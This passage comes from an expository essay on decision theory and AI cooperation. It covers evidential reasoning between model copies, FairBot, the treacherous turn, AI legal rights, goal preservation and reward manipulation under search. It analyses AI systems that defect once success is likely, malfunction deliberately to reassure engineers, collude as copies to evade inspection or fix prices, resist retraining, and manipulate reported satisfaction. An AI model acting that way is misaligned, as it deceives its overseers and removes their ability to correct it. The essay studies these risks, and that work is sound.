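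A program can approximate the oracle but cannot compute it exactly. Leike and colleagues describe a search that fills in rough answers to the first *k* questions, runs each program for *k* steps to check that the answers are consistent, then moves on to more questions and finer answers. When it gets stuck, it backtracks. Each answer eventually settles, though nobody can tell when it has. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version of AIXI, partly because it is easier to approximate than the original, but they consider its need for unlimited computation a serious limitation.

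### Equilibrium without cooperation

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to these agents if they know what game they are playing. If they also have to learn the rules, they can get stuck with strategies they could improve on. In matching pennies, for example, suppose the player who wins when the coins match repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always shows heads. The first player wins two rounds in three. It could win every round by always showing heads, and the second could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads. But if both have dogmatic priors of the kind described earlier, each expects a disaster if it departs from its routine, so neither learns that it could do better.

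Leike and his coauthors avoid this by using Thompson sampling to make the agents explore more. They proved that if all the agents do this, the probability that each one's strategy is within any small margin ε of the best reply to the others approaches 1 over time. This holds in any computable environment with any finite number of agents. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives similar results for known repeated games and for unknown ones.

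In a prisoner's dilemma played once, however, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Agents at this equilibrium predict each other perfectly and earn 1 each, although mutual cooperation would have earned them 3 each.

The repeated game also has cooperative equilibria if the players care enough about the future, but the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that two Thompson samplers may not end up cooperating, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance. These results show that ideal agents can understand each other, which removes one obstacle to cooperation, but they don't give the agents a new reason to cooperate.

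### Agents that learn from their own choices

Suppose an AI agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and has conclusive proof that its opponent is a copy. Both make their choice by the same process, so if neither acts at random, either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each.

Philosophers disagree about what a selfish agent should do here. Under causal decision theory, an agent should judge an action by what it would bring about. The agent's move doesn't affect its copy's move, so if *q* is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating earns 3*q* and defecting earns 1 + 3*q*. Defecting is better by 1 for any *q*. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should pick the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. If it learned that it had cooperated, it could infer that its copy had cooperated too, so it cooperates.

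AIXI can't reason in the second way, because it learns nothing from its own actions. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google describe agents that do learn from their actions. Each hypothesis such an agent considers is a whole universe that includes the agent itself. The agent predicts both its actions and its percepts, and updates on both. When it considers cooperating, it gives more weight to universes in which an agent like itself cooperates, and in many of these, other similar agents cooperate too.

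The authors call this link between the agent and its surroundings functional similarity. Agents can be similar because they have a common origin, as when a company runs many copies of one model, or because they have arrived separately at the same solution to a problem. If $w$ is the agent's prior, $\pi$ a strategy the agent might have and $\nu$ an environment it might be in, the similarity is

$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

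*S* compares how likely the agent thinks the strategy and environment are to occur together with how likely that would be if they were independent. Suppose the agent gives each a probability of 1/64 and the combination a probability of 1/128. If they were independent, the combination would have a probability of 1/4,096. The agent's estimate is 32 times that, so *S* is log₂ 32, or 5 bits. In a universe with that strategy and environment, taking the similarity into account lowers an upper bound on the agent's total prediction error from 12 bits to 7.

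A preference for simple hypotheses favours those in which agents are similar. If a program for each agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two different agents takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of one agent takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the universal prior always makes an agent's strategy somewhat informative about its environment, but that information may not be enough to change what the agent does.

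### How similar must the other player be?

Suppose the agent thinks that the other player will make the same move as itself with probability *p*, whichever move it makes. If it cooperates, it gets 3 when the other matches it and 0 otherwise, so it expects 3*p*. If it defects, it gets 1 when the other matches it and 4 otherwise, so it expects

$$p+4(1-p)=4-3p.$$

Cooperating is better when 3*p* is more than 4 − 3*p*, or when *p* is above 2/3. At *p* = 0.9, cooperating earns 2.7 and defecting earns 1.3. At *p* = 0.6, the figures are 1.8 and 2.2, so even an evidential reasoner defects against a player that is more likely than not to make the same choice.

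The threshold depends on the payoffs. Meulemans et al. use rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which raises the threshold to 3/4. If a lone defector earned 10 instead of 4 in the game used here, the threshold would rise to 5/6.

More generally, let $q_C$ be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent does, and $q_D$ the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. An evidential reasoner cooperates when

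$$3q_C>1+3q_D,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad q_C-q_D>\tfrac13.$$

In this calculation, the other player's friendliness doesn't affect which choice is better. Against someone who cooperates 95% of the time regardless of what the agent does, cooperating earns 2.85 on average and defecting earns 3.85. For cooperating to be the better choice, the agent has to believe that the other player's choice is correlated with its own.

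An agent can meet the condition by believing that the other player is more than 1/3 likely to be an exact copy of itself, and that the other player's move is otherwise independent of its own. This agrees with the first threshold, because a player that is a copy with probability 1/3 and otherwise tosses a coin will match the agent's move with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

### Finding out that the other player is a copy

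In practice an agent may not know at first whether it faces a copy of itself. Meulemans and his coauthors analyze a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two copies that start with this uncertainty. Neither copy gives any weight to future rounds, so fear of punishment can't explain any cooperation. Each assigns a prior probability α to the other being a copy, and 1 − α to the other following a strategy drawn at random from some large collection.

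With the payoffs used here and an α of 10%, both agents defect in the first round, because 10% is less than 1/3. But the fact that they made the same move is evidence that they are copies. Suppose a randomly drawn strategy that faces constant defection has a 50% chance of defecting in the first round, a 30% chance of defecting in the first two, and a 20% chance of defecting in the first three. After three rounds of mutual defection, each agent's belief that the other is a copy has risen to

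$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times0.2}\approx 36\%.$$

This is above 1/3, so both agents cooperate in the fourth round and from then on. If the other player had only seemed to be a copy and had defected in that round, the agent would have lost 1 and gone back to defecting.

The result depends heavily on the prior. Some strategies defect forever, and an agent that has seen only mutual defection can't distinguish them from a copy of itself. If these strategies make up 10% of the collection, an agent that starts with an α below about 4.8% never becomes sure enough to cooperate. Two such copies then defect forever, although each would have done better if both had started out thinking it more likely that they were alike.

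The paper's general theorem covers both outcomes. It assumes an infinitely repeated game in which the agents know the payoffs, see every move and plan optimally. Their beliefs must contain a grain of truth and must give every possible history some positive probability, so that an agent can work out what any move would be evidence of. After some finite time, the agents almost certainly come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best by its own beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. The beliefs can be wrong about moves that nobody makes. For example, two agents that always cooperate may each believe that if it defected, the other would too, and never find out whether this is true.

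If the agents also start with the same beliefs, their play comes close to an *embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's strategy is the best one given a shared account of how the others' choices would vary with its own. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the others' choices wouldn't vary with its own. When copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma once, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

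The theorem leaves open how long convergence takes, and it becomes much weaker when the agents must also learn their rewards. In that setting, any fixed, deterministic strategies form a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents hold certain dogmatic beliefs. The paper concludes that such agents need to explore more, but leaves how to do this for future work.

Predicting one's own actions can also cause trouble. Wyeth discusses an agent that wants to swim to another island and is an excellent swimmer. If it plans only one step ahead and relies on a prediction of its later behaviour, it may worry that it would let itself sink once in the water. It therefore never jumps in and never learns that it would have swum. Such an agent might also turn down a long cooperative project because it didn't trust itself to finish.

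AIXI could also cooperate with its copy, but it would do so out of a mistaken belief that its move caused the copy's. One of its hypotheses is that the other player copies AIXI's move. If two identical AIXIs play a symmetric game and break ties in the same way, they see the same history and make the same move every time, so this hypothesis's predictions are always correct. Meulemans and his coauthors show that agents which, like AIXI, treat their own actions as external can settle on cooperation in this way.

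### Reading the other player's program

An agent that can read the other player's program doesn't have to guess how similar they are. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before moving. One program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, even though the game is played only once. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

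This also works for causal reasoners, because the text of one program affects how the other acts. But comparing texts is fragile. If one player renames a variable, both programs defect even though they are otherwise identical.

Mihaly Barasz and colleagues proposed a more robust method in 2014. Their program, FairBot, reads the other program and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with it. Otherwise, it defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote them in different ways. To see why, let *S* be the statement that both cooperate. If *S* were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and *S* would be true. This reasoning proves that if *S* is provable, then *S* is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a formal system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the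 statement. So *S* is provable, and both FairBots cooperate.

FairBot as described has unlimited time to look for a proof. Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, and showed that two such FairBots still cooperate if their limits are large enough. Suppose the shortest suitable proof is a million symbols long. Two programs that stop at 100,000 symbols both defect and get 1 each, while two that search up to ten million cooperate and get 3 each. If only one can search that far, both defect, because the weaker program finds no proof and the stronger one can't prove that the weaker will cooperate. The less capable player's limit therefore determines whether they cooperate. Here a limit on computation prevents cooperation, whereas in the finitely repeated game a limit on memory could keep selfish players cooperating.

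Mutual defection is still possible, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. To cooperate, the players also need to know that the program they have read is the one that will run. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody has a practical way to prove that such a system will keep an agreement. More computing power would help only if the systems were also built so that others could prove how they would behave.

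Greater skill doesn't make these programs more cooperative with every opponent. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it a payoff of 4. Barasz and his coauthors also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against programs that always cooperate.

### Is it rational to treat a choice as evidence?

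Causal decision theorists reject the argument for cooperating with a copy. The philosopher David Lewis, who discussed the case in 1979, held that defection is rational. By the time an agent chooses, it can't control its copy's choice, and defecting earns it one more point whatever the copy does. On this view, cooperating gives the agent evidence that its copy will cooperate too, but it doesn't cause the copy to cooperate, and the agent loses a point.

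A medical example illustrates the objection. Suppose a gene makes people both fond of smoking and prone to cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Starting to smoke would then be evidence of having the gene, so evidential decision theory seems to advise against it, even though abstaining can't change anyone's genes. Defenders reply that people who already know how much they want to smoke learn nothing more about their genes by smoking. The copy case is different because an agent can't know what its copy will choose before making the same decision itself. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, also treats the two cases differently. Under this theory, an agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different result. Its copy's choice would change too, because both are making the same decision, but nobody's genes would.

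Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for using the evidential theory. It allows new ways to cooperate, and it fits today's predictive models, which estimate how likely one thing is given another rather than what would happen if someone intervened. The first reason assumes that cooperation is desirable and doesn't show that the theory is the right account of rational choice. They also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues that causal reasoners make choices that are inconsistent over time. The second reason makes it plausible that an AI system could reason this way without anyone intending it. But Meulemans and colleagues note that developers usually then train the agent with a form of reinforcement learning that uses the predictive model only as a starting point for its behaviour. That training could produce a different way of deciding.

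Even a causal reasoner might want its copies to cooperate. Before making them, it could change its own program so that they will all cooperate with each other, which would cause each copy to get 3 instead of 1. So capable agents of either kind might cooperate with their own copies. The causal reasoner's method wouldn't work with strangers that think as it does, because changing its own program has no effect on theirs.

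### Similar to whom?

None of these arguments gives a far more capable agent much reason to cooperate with people. An AI system trained on human writing may share some human habits of thought, but the evidential argument works only if the person's choice is correlated with the agent's own. If the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the person's decision process matches its own, and otherwise treats the person's choice as independent, the expected payoff from defecting is 0.85 higher than from cooperating.

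More capability could weaken the link further. An agent that can predict a person very accurately from past behaviour learns almost nothing more about the person from its own choice. If it is 99% sure that the person will cooperate whatever it does, it expects 2.97 from cooperating and 3.97 from defecting. Reading source code doesn't help either, because a person can't check a proof about how the agent will act, and the agent can't read a person's program. A person who simply trusts the agent is like the unconditional cooperator that PrudentBot exploits.

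Copies of one model are about as similar as two agents can be, and people may not want them to cooperate. Suppose two shops each use a copy of the same model to set prices. If both cooperate by keeping prices high, each earns 3. If only one undercuts the other, it earns 4. If both undercut, each earns 1 and customers get low prices. Two copies that reason evidentially, each treating its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose, would keep prices high without communicating, so an investigator looking for secret messages would find none.

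The same problem can arise when a company has one copy of a model check another's work. Suppose each copy inspects the other, and the company sets the rewards as a prisoner's dilemma, so that a copy earns more by reporting what it finds, whatever the other does. Two selfish strangers would report each other, but two copies might cover for each other because each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. The company could use a separately developed model as the inspector, which would give each model less reason to think this way. How much this would help depends on how differently the two models make decisions, and models trained on much the same data may be more alike than their developers expect.

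## How does growing power change an agent's reasons to cooperate?

People dealing with a far more capable agent can't assume that it will choose as they do, and they can't check a proof of how it will act. They can still hope that it benefits more from cooperating than from the alternatives, or that its goals include their welfare. Growing power affects these two reasons to cooperate differently.

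### When does defection start to pay?

Suppose cooperation is worth $C$ to a selfish agent, successful defection $W$ and failed defection $L$, where $W$ is the largest of the three and $L$ the smallest. If defection succeeds with probability $p$, the agent expects $pW+(1-p)L$ from it. That is more than $C$ when

$$p>\frac{C-L}{W-L}.$$

If $C$ is 10, $W$ is 100 and $L$ is 0, the agent defects once its chance of success exceeds 10%.

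The trading agent whose partner weighs some of the deliveries follows the same rule. It cheats only if the chance of discovery is below 5%, so its threshold for success is 95%. The threshold is this high because the agent can gain very little by cheating and could lose a lot.

An agent that gets better at concealment or at fighting raises $p$, but capability can change the other three numbers too. If the agent learns to keep a copy of itself out of reach, it loses less if it fails, and raising $L$ from 0 to 5 lowers the threshold from 10% to about 5%. If it could make ten times as much use of whatever it seized, $W$ would be 1,000 and the threshold 1%. But new skills might also make the agent a more valuable trading partner. If they raised $C$ to 50, the threshold would be 50%.

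Carl Shulman argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) that an AI which could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity is less worrying than the analysis of very powerful AIs suggests. Such an AI would be less likely to succeed if it tried, and so would have less motive to try.

### The treacherous turn

Suppose an agent will defect once its chance of success exceeds 10%. As that chance rises from 1% to 9%, the agent's behaviour doesn't change. When the chance reaches 11%, the agent defects, though its goals are the same as before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of reversal a treacherous turn.

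In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines how people might fail to see the danger coming. Driverless cars have fewer accidents as their software improves, and military robots hit fewer wrong targets. People conclude that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in a closed environment, where it behaves better the more intelligent they make it, so they let it out. Bostrom argues that the trend can be real and still reverse, because past a certain level of ability a strategy that used to work well can suddenly backfire.

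*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, distinguishes two levels of ability. An agent past the first level can take what it wants by force instead of trading for it, and an agent past the second can stop its operators from shutting it down or changing its goals. An agent below the second level has a reason to seem friendly even if it has nothing to trade.

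An agent that expects to grow stronger may delay defecting even when defection is already worth more than cooperation. Suppose successful defection is worth 100, and the agent's chance of success is 15% now and will be 90% next year. Defecting now is worth 15. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 90 = 45, even if there is a 50% chance that its developers replace it first and leave it with nothing. An agent that is almost certain to be replaced soon may instead defect early. If cooperation is then worth only 1 to it, any chance of success above 1% makes defection the better choice, so it may try something that will very probably fail.

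Bostrom warns against assuming that the agent must want to survive. If it expects its developers to build a successor with similar goals, it might deliberately malfunction in a way that reassures them. The engineers who examined the failure would think they had learned something important and would trust the next system too much.

Good behaviour by a weak agent is poor evidence of how it would behave if it became strong. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to care about people or to be cooperating only until it can get away with defecting. If the second kind of agent never misjudges when it can get away with it, both kinds behave identically while weak, so even a thousand days of good behaviour should leave the observer's estimate at fifty-fifty.

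Real agents make mistakes, which helps the observer. If an observer starts out 50% sure that an agent cares, the value of a clean test record depends on how often an agent that was only waiting for a chance to defect would give itself away. A clumsy one that slipped in one test out of twenty would get through sixty tests only about 5% of the time, so sixty clean tests would make the observer about 96% sure that the agent cares. A more capable one that slipped only once in a thousand tests would get through all sixty about 94% of the time, so the observer's confidence would rise only to 51.5%. The same record is therefore much weaker evidence when it comes from a more capable agent. Mistakes also give some reason for hope, because if many weak systems were waiting for a chance to defect, some of them should misjudge it and defect too early, while people could still stop them.

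### Can law and trade raise the value of cooperation?

People can try to make cooperation worth more to a selfish agent that weighs it against defection. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that current law makes it worth less. An AI system is its owner's property, so a company that finds its system pursuing unwanted goals may legally shut it down or retrain it, and has a strong commercial reason to do so. A system that understands this expects to gain very little from cooperating.

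Their model treats people and AIs as two players who can each attack or leave the other alone. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack by people. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000, and if both do, each gets 1,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to lose everything. Salib and Goldstein first consider giving it a right not to be deleted, which would leave it with 1,500 if it obeyed people who exploited it. That is more than the 1,000 it would get from fighting, so it obeys, and people get 3,500. But this solution depends on the exact payoffs. If a lone attacker got 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and would end up with less than the 3,000 they could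 get by leaving the AI alone. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since it only moves value from them to the AI.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Courts can enforce small bargains like this, but not a promise by the two sides not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left. Small bargains also create value instead of moving it around. In the model, each trade earns each side 3, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

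This total gives distant trades the same weight as the next one. If there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that the relationship ends for some other reason, the expected total is only 3,000, and attacking is still better. Trading is better only if that chance is below 0.06%.

The comparison also gives the winner of a conflict a single payment and nothing afterwards. If the winner could then earn 2 per round alone, a trader would gain on it by only 1 per round and would need 5,000 rounds to catch up. If the winner could earn 3 alone, the trader would never catch up. How much people add to what the agent could earn alone therefore matters more than the total wealth the trade creates.

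Even when trade is worth more than conquest, each side has to trust the other to choose trade too. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium in Salib and Goldstein's final model, because neither side wants to trade while the other attacks. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice when the chance that the other side attacks at the outset is below 50%. If trade is worth only 5,100, that chance has to be below about 9%. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help with this too, by signalling that people mean to trade.

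### Would a stronger agent still need people?

An agent can gain from trading with people even if it does every job better than they do. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 units of research or service 10 computers, while a person can produce 1 unit of research or service 5 computers. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each computer it services, while the person gives up only a fifth of a unit. If the AI gives the person 1 unit of research for each computer the person services, both gain. Economists call this comparative advantage. If the AI becomes ten times better at research and no better at servicing computers, it gives up 100 units for each computer it services, so it gains even more from the trade.

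The argument fails if people use up resources the AI could use more productively. The person in the example saves the AI half an hour, or 50 units of research, minus the pay. But if the energy and land that keep the person alive could instead run another copy of the AI for that hour, that copy could produce 100 units. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this exception, and they also accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, since it could win a conflict while losing almost nothing and would not need to hand over any tasks. They expect the incentive to last until an AI is extremely powerful.

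War destroys resources that the two sides could otherwise divide, which leaves room for a deal at any balance of power, though the terms may be bad for the weaker side. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war between people and an AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can therefore expect 40% from fighting, and both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning were 90%, it could expect 72% from fighting, and people could expect 8%. Peace would still be possible, but people could get at most 28%.

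An expected change in power can itself cause a conflict. Suppose the odds are even today and fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources, but people expect the AI's chance of winning to reach 90% before the two sides divide them. People can get 40% on average by fighting now and at most 28% by waiting, because the AI could by then get 72% by fighting. The AI might promise to leave them half, but it would have no selfish reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to improve themselves partly because an expected jump in the AI's power would make people's other promises to it less believable.

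Their own proposal might also speed up the shift, since an AI that owns property can buy computers, weapons or influence. They would make its rights conditional on duties, such as not increasing its own capabilities without human oversight and letting regulators monitor how it uses its computing power. Fines would depend on how far a violation moved the AI towards becoming ungovernable, because the violation might cause no immediate harm. These rules work only while courts can still impose losses on the AI.

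*Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a more basic objection. A superintelligence might care about many strange things, and living, free humans would not be the best means to any of them. If some of its wants could never be fully satisfied, it would always have a use for the resources that people occupy. In terms of the threshold, $W$ would keep growing while $C$ stayed limited by what people can offer.

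This depends on the agent's wants being open-ended. An agent that is nearly satisfied with a modest share might value cooperation at 10, total victory at only 10.5, and failure at 0. It would then defect only if its chance of success were above 95%. Shulman points to AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and to credible commitments to meet those demands, as ways to favour cooperation. But an agent that is certain to win would still defect for the extra half point.

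### An agent that cares, and can rewrite itself

An agent whose goals include people's welfare may have no such threshold. In the earlier example, cooperation is worth 10 to the agent. Suppose successful defection gains it 100 but reduces people's welfare by 200, while failed defection and cooperation don't affect people. If the agent values people's welfare at a fraction *w* of its own, successful defection is worth 100 − 200*w* to it. With a *w* of 0.2, that is 60, and the threshold rises from 10% to 17%. With a *w* above 0.45, successful defection is worth less than cooperation, so the agent would cooperate even if it were certain of winning.

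That helps only if the agent keeps caring, and a capable agent may be able to rewrite its own program. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced systems will protect their goals from modification. An agent judges a proposed change by its current goals, and a future self with different goals would usually do less to achieve them. The *Church Times* quotes his example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist changed its goals so that it enjoyed burning books, its future self would destroy what it now wants to preserve.

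The same reasoning applies to the trading agent with a *w* of one half. Without its concern for its partner, it would deliver short, gaining 1 and costing the partner 3. By its present standards that is a loss of 0.5, so it does not want to remove the concern. Greater foresight helps it see more clearly what it would do without the concern.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. A utility function is a rule that scores how good each outcome is. In their model every action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that chooses the utility function or the policy the agent will have next. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value of

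$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}u_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the utility *k* steps from now and γ is a discount factor, like δ in the repeated game. Three kinds of agent differ in which utility function they use to score the future and in which policy they expect to follow.

The running example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug. It can type a certain command instead of a move to replace its utility function with one that always gives the top score of 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, so that a score of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. Suppose also that good chess scores 0.5 per step on average and careless chess 0.1, and that the agent would play carelessly once it no longer cared about winning. The three agents then value their futures as follows.

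| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects to follow | Value if it rewrites its goal | Value if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goal | Either policy | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its future policy | 1 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal, and in the worst case it then cares only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that changing its goal would affect how it acts, so it is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will perform just as well by its original utility function, in every situation it reaches. The agent may still rewrite its code in harmless ways, for example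 to make it faster.

Bill Hibbard obtained a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains from it. Everitt and colleagues removed that restriction, so their result also holds for an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that nobody else modifies it. It covers changes to the agent's goal but not to its evidence, so the chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who has won. It also assumes that the agent's changes to itself don't affect what it observes. This fails when others can read the agent's program. Suppose a partner trades only with agents whose code gives the partner's welfare a weight of at least 0.4. A selfish agent that rewrites itself to meet this condition earns 3 a week instead of 1, so the change serves its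 current goal. Transparency could improve a selfish agent in this way, though a partner with worse motives could demand a harmful change.

*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's argument posted on the website LessWrong, finds strong evidence that AI systems could develop such drives, but not that they very probably would. The theorem doesn't establish the stronger claim either, because nobody has shown that training produces realistic agents rather than hedonistic or ignorant ones.

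### Does intelligence favour good goals?

A selfish agent has as much reason to preserve its selfishness as a caring agent has to preserve its concern for others. It therefore matters whether intelligence tends to bring good goals with it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. AIXI provides a simple argument for this, because the reward in its formula can stand for nearly anything while the rest of the formula stays the same. Everitt and colleagues point out that, for an agent that can't modify itself, any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives maximum utility whenever the agent's latest action agrees with the policy.

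Some philosophers hold that moral knowledge motivates by itself. If they are right, an agent that fully understood why cruelty is wrong would want to avoid it, and a superintelligence would presumably understand this better than people do. A defender of the thesis can reply that AIXI could predict everything a moral philosopher would write and still pick whichever action maximised its reward. The objector can insist that AIXI wouldn't *really* understand morality, but this makes the objection much less reassuring, since an agent could evidently defeat people without that kind of understanding.

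A stronger objection is that the thesis concerns only what is possible. Developers don't choose goals at random, and the training that makes a system capable might also tend to give it certain goals. The thesis is compatible with that, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a dangerous combination of capability and goals is.

Another difficulty is that AIXI neatly separates its goal from its intelligence, and real systems may not. A system with conflicting tendencies has no single utility function to preserve. In his *AGI-08 Talk*, published on the website Self-Aware Systems in 2009, Omohundro expects self-improving systems to want to clarify their goals. For example, a program that wants to play both chess and checkers has to decide how much weight to give each.

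That clarification could make an agent more cooperative or less. Imagine a trading agent that gives its partner's welfare a weight of one half when a problem is described in terms of people, and zero when it is described in terms of money. If the agent doesn't fear discovery, it delivers in full only when the weight is above one third, which happens about half the time. If it resolves the inconsistency by averaging the two weights, it gets one quarter and never delivers in full unless it fears discovery. If it decides that the description in terms of people is the right one, it always delivers in full. Omohundro's argument explains why the agent would keep whichever weight it settled on, but not which weight it would choose.

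### When the goal no longer fits the world

An agent can also keep its goal but lose track of what the goal refers to, which AI theorists call an ontological crisis. Suppose the warehouse agent first models the supervisor's wellbeing as a single quantity, and its goal is to keep that quantity high. As it learns more, it adopts a better model with separate entries for her mood, health and plans, but none for her overall wellbeing. The agent has to translate its old goal into the new terms. If her mood and health have always risen and fallen together, nothing in its experience favours one translation over another.

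This problem doesn't arise in Everitt and colleagues' theorem, because their utility functions score histories of actions and percepts, whose meaning doesn't change as the agent learns. But an agent that judges success by its percepts may prefer to fake them, as in the delusion box. A goal that refers to the agent's model of the world, as Hibbard proposed, can prevent this, but may have to be translated whenever the model changes.

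People handle changes like this fairly well. A parent who learns that children are made of atoms doesn't stop loving them. But people have a shared biology and upbringing to guide the translation, and without these an artificial agent might settle on one that its developers would find bizarre. The choice of translation may also make no visible difference at first. An agent that serves the supervisor's mood and one that serves her health will behave alike until the first becomes capable enough to improve her mood at the expense of her health.

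### A nearly right goal under stronger search

Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by giving useful answers, being pleasant and making money, and it gets better at all of these. Then it becomes able to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more fully and reliably. This treacherous turn doesn't require any earlier deception, because the AI may not have thought of the plan until it became clever enough.

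A calculation shows how more search can turn a good goal into a bad one. Suppose an agent wants its partner to be well off, but measures this by how satisfied the partner reports being. It examines some number of randomly chosen plans and carries out the one it expects to produce the highest report. Nearly all plans are honest. Their real value to the partner is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the partner reports it accurately. But one plan in a million manipulates the partner into reporting 11 when its real value is −100.

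| Plans examined | Chance of choosing manipulation | Average report | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 10.1 | −0.5 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 11.0 | −100 |

At first the agent's search mostly finds better honest plans, and the partner benefits. The real value peaks when the agent examines about 300 plans. Beyond that, there is hardly any honest value left to find, and further search mainly raises the chance of finding a manipulative plan. The reports keep improving throughout. An agent that examines 1,000 plans would also have about a 90% chance of passing a hundred trials without choosing manipulation.

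The result depends on these invented numbers. If manipulation raised the reported score only to 9, an agent that searched widely would nearly always find an honest plan that scored higher. The damage depends on whether the highest scores come from honest plans or from flaws in the measure.

The effect of greater capability also depends on how the agent chooses. Suppose that, like the quantiliser described earlier, it picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of all plans. Only one in 10,000 of those is manipulative, so the average real value is about 9.9 however much computing power the agent has. The partner loses very little compared with the best honest plan, and more capability does no harm. But this holds only if the agent keeps to the rule, and by its own measure it would score higher if it dropped the rule and searched for the maximum.

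Goal preservation now works against the partner. If the partner discovers the manipulation and asks the developers to retrain the agent, the agent expects the reports to fall from 11 to about 10. This gives it a reason to resist, and whether it does depends on its chance of success, as it would for a selfish agent. Everitt and colleagues accept that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. If its designers planned to replace that function gradually as it learned what people value, it would want to modify itself to stop learning.

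A designer could instead build the agent to play the assistance game. Learning then changes the agent's beliefs about what its partner wants but not its utility function, so it has a reason to keep listening. That reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident. Once it is sure what its partner wants, it will treat an objection as the partner's mistake. If it is wrong, it will resist correction like any other agent with a nearly right goal.

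## Would kindness learned from human data survive further learning?

An agent that cares about people has a reason to keep caring, as long as it controls how it changes. Trained systems rarely have that control, because their developers retrain them and some may keep learning while they work. Language models are considerate at least partly because they learned to predict what people write, and most people are considerate most of the time. The models might not stay considerate after learning a great deal that no person wrote down.

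### Imitation and search

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, expects the kindness to disappear. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefits it, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies. His argument has four steps:

1. An AI that founds companies or opens up new sciences can't be acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. In practice there are only two explanations, imitative learning and consequentialist search.
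2. An AI that imitates people takes on their kindness, but it can't get far beyond what people already know.
3. An AI that searches for whatever best brings about a preferred future can get far beyond it, but is ruthless by default.
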